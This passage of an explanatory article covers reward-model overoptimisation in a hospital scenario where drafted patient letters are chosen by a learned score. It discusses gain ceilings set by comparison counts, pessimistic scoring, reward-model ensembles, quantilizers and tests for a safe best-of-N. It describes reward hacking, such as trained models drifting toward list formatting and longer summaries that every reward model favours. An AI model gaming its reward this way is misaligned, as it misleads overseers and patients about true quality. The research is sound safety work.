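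The fall probably comes from letters unlike those in the data. If the longer draft in each compared pair was usually the better one, the model may give its highest score to a five-page letter. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error mostly explains β.

A KL limit that works for one method may be wrong for another. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to get the same improvement. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence and only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, though the paper cautions that this may depend on the training settings.

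### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues addressed the missing link between the amount of data and the useful amount of optimisation. They prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality over the reference policy is at most

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

- M is the number of comparisons.
- K is the KL budget, in nats.
- σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible responses, which the model assumes follows a bell curve.
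- p is the chance that any given response would be a suitable answer to a given prompt. A higher p means that comparisons made for one patient's notes are more useful for other patients.

The smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM) sets the ceiling, and the proof handles them separately. The limit from K takes three steps:

1. The reference policy picks responses without knowing their true quality, so its average gain is zero.
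2. A standard inequality limits how much a shift of K nats can raise an average. Here it gives a gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t.
3. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from the data has a more intuitive proof:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Nobody has evidence about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average.
2. For a given prompt, at most about 2pM of the compared responses are suitable.
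3. Even someone who knew the exact quality of those responses could only choose the best. The best of m draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Allowing for the option of choosing none of them adds the 1 in the formula.

Suppose p is 0.01. With 500 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is ln 11, or 2.40, so the ceiling is 2.19σ. K reaches 2.40 nats near best-of-29, and drawing more drafts than that can't raise the ceiling further. With 50,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, the ceiling is 3.72σ, which is 70% higher.

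The table shows how much p matters, but it doesn't mean the hospital should use best-of-29. Nobody measures p in practice, and Aouad and colleagues call it a "stylized" measure.

| p | Ceiling with 500 comparisons | Where K reaches the data limit | Ceiling with 50,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.18σ | best-of-4 or 5 | 3.04σ |
| 0.01 | 2.19σ | best-of-29 | 3.72σ |
| 0.1 | 3.04σ | best-of-274 | 4.29σ |

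The hospital may also fall well short of the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues prove that comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses can get within a constant factor of a similar formula. But the proof requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 80,000 comparisons when p is 0.01. With 500 comparisons, this design would cover only 31 responses, and most prompts would have no suitable answer among them.

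Under the formula, true quality also levels off with harder optimisation and does not fall. In this model, an ideal score would equal the expected true quality given all the answers, so optimising it harder might not help, but on average it would do no harm. Optimising against real reward models does harm because they give high scores to letters for which there is little evidence.

The researchers' experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, described earlier, supports the formula's dependence on M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward models trained on error-free labels, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from √ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. For the larger reward models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, √ln M fitted better when the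 labels had no errors.

The gold scores didn't follow a bell curve either. On all four prompts the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. They also found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which the hospital can't do, and they left human preferences and policy training to future work. The result is good evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but it doesn't give the hospital a safe value of N.

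### Marking down what the data barely cover

More comparisons don't always make it safe to choose the highest-scoring option. In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, clinicians compare letters A and B many times but compare B with C only once. If B happens to win that single comparison with C, the fitted model favours jargon, however many more times clinicians compare A with B.

Pessimism means ranking options by their fitted score minus a multiple of its uncertainty. An evenly matched comparison provides 0.25 units of Fisher information, so with one comparison the weight on jargon has a standard error of about 2 points. With 400 comparisons, the weight on summaries has a standard error of about 0.1. If the fitted weights are 1.5 for jargon and 0.1 for a summary, subtracting two standard errors lowers them to about −2.5 and −0.1.

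| Letter | True value | Fitted score | Cautious score, 400 comparisons | Cautious score, 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: jargon and summary | −0.9 | 1.6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| B: jargon only | −1 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| C: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: summary only | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.06 |

A has the highest fitted score but is one point worse than D. With 400 comparisons, C has the highest cautious score and is only 0.1 points worse than D. With 10,000, D has the highest cautious score because the uncertainty about summaries has shrunk. The letters with jargon still have a large penalty because their scores depend on a single comparison.

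Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss from a pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, if the data cover the best option well. When they simulated this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank as data accumulated, but the loss from maximising the fitted score did not.

However, the repair depends on the baseline. The table gives every letter's score relative to C, so only the letters with jargon get a large penalty. If the team measured from B instead, C and D would get the large penalty, because there is equally little evidence that they differ from B in value. The pessimistic choice would then be B, or A once there were enough comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common kind of option in the data as the baseline, which here is B. The hospital would do better to use a standard letter that it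 already considers acceptable.

This calculation also assumes a linear score. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not work directly for neural networks, and that one substitute is to keep the policy close to its reference. This substitute is a crude form of pessimism because it penalises every change, including those the comparisons strongly support.

DPO has the same weakness. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes two options with almost equal estimated rewards, where the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. Both DPO and ordinary reward maximisation choose the option with the less certain estimate. The paper adds pessimism to DPO, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N.

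### Several reward models instead of one

For neural networks, developers often estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the models' scores. Suppose five models give one letter scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five give another letter 1.5.

| Rule | First letter | Second letter |
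|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours the first letter even though one model rates it very poorly. The other two rules favour the second.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the researchers made 25% of them wrong. They then combined the five models' scores and chose the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses. Using the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, produced no visible overoptimisation, with or without wrong labels. Using the mean alone still produced overoptimisation when some labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, all three rules improved the final gold score, which the larger model assigns, by up to about 75% over a single reward model.

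Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance was worse. These results are encouraging, but the standard dataset had 46,000 prompts, and no people judged the outputs.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times. The resulting reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Similar test accuracy therefore doesn't mean that two reward models will have the same effect when a team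 optimises against them.

Ensembles of reward models worked best when their members differed in pretraining. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N with one of the largest reward models beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining raised it to 90%. A win meant a higher score from a still larger reward model. The rule for combining the members' scores generally made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

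None of the ensembles removed errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers. Every reward model rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise. The researchers explain that models can disagree usefully near their training data and still make the same mistake far from it.

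This is a serious problem for the hospital, because its refitted models all share the same pretrained features. Fitting scoring heads to embeddings from several different language models would take little compute and should add some variety. But all the heads would still learn from the same clinicians' answers, including any mis-clicks, and those answers would not cover letters that nobody compared.

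The team also needs to put the models' scores on a common scale before taking the lowest. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so one model's low score might reflect only an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty in training to keep scores near zero. With an existing ensemble, the hospital could choose one standard letter and subtract each model's score for it from that model's other scores.

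Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent models:

J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and 20 are equivalent to 1.9, and adding more models can't raise this above 2.

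Apart from any error that is the same for every response to the prompt, the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln N) on average, where v is the variance of the combined error and N is the number of candidates. This bound assumes that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution.

| Reward models | Drafts | Largest average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
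| One | 16 | 2.4 points |
| Five, with a correlation of 0.5 | 16 | 1.8 points |
| Unlimited, with a correlation of 0.5 | 16 | 1.7 points |
| One | 4 | 1.7 points |

Reducing the number of drafts from 16 to 4 lowers this bound as much as adding an unlimited number of models would, but it also gives the team fewer good letters to choose from.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model gives reassuring letters 2 points too many, the scores look the same as they would if clinicians really valued reassurance that much. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as clinicians' ratings of the selected letters.

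One clinician's ratings aren't quite enough, because that clinician's mistakes look like an error shared by all the models. If two clinicians rate the same letters and make independent mistakes, the team can distinguish the clinicians' mistakes from the models' shared error. It calculates the models' errors against each clinician's ratings separately and keeps only the pattern that appears in both.

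Instead of combining separate scores, one can have the reward model predict a distribution of possible rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula that turns this distribution into a single reward for ordinary training. A distribution learned from 400 comparisons can still be confidently wrong about unfamiliar letters.

### Picking at random from the best few

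A quantilizer limits the harm from errors without having to estimate where they are. *New paper* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) introduced the idea, which came from Jessica Taylor at the institute. Taylor was concerned about systems that maximise a goal that leaves out something important, such as a goal of making money on the stock market that doesn't include avoiding a crash.

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by learned score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. Apart from ties at the cutoff, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides each selected output's original probability by q and sets the others to zero. No output can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If harm is never negative, expected harm can't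 grow by more than a factor of 1/q either.

For q = 10%, the hospital could draw 20 drafts and choose randomly between the top two. If one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, at most one chosen letter in 100 will contain it, even if the reward model gives drafts with the error its highest scores.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, since it can make a rare error at most N times as common. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst-case limit as the quantilizer in this example. On average, the reward model scores the quantilizer's letter above a fresh draft 93% of the time, compared with 91% for the letter chosen by best-of-10.

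The difference from reinforcement learning matters more, because a KL penalty sets no such limit on individual outputs.

The guarantee depends on how good the reference policy is. If 5% of the current drafts misstate a dose, a tenfold limit still allows half the chosen letters to do so. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A quantilizer also can't produce a kind of letter that the drafter never writes. Its small risk on each letter adds up over thousands of patients.

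*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting how strongly an AI agent optimises would significantly reduce its performance and would probably not be a cost-effective safety measure. This objection applies more to agents doing difficult tasks than to a hospital choosing among drafts that are already good. Either way, the hospital still needs its separate check for clinical errors.

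### Finding the stopping point

No formula gives the hospital a reliable limit, but it can measure one. The team could take new patients' notes, sample 16 draft letters for each, and use the cautious score to choose the best of the first 4 and the best of all 16. Clinicians would then compare the two letters without knowing which was which. If the same letter is chosen both times, no comparison is needed.

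As with the two versions of the drafter, about 65 comparisons would be enough if one setting wins 60% of the time. If best-of-16 doesn't clearly win, the hospital should stay with best-of-4. If it does win, the team can test best-of-64 against it. A team using reinforcement learning could compare checkpoints saved during training in the same way.

Fresh comparisons can also move the peak. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the effect of collecting new comparisons and fitting a new reward model between rounds of training. Over k equal rounds covering a total distance d, the predicted extra gain is βd ln k.

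Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5 for reinforcement learning. The gain from a single round then peaks at 1.36 points, when d = 2.7 (7.4 nats). Covering the same distance in two rounds would add another 0.94 points. This estimate assumes that the distances add up and that each round has an equally good reward model, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. It also doesn't apply to splitting the existing 400 comparisons into two rounds of 200, because both reward models would be worse.
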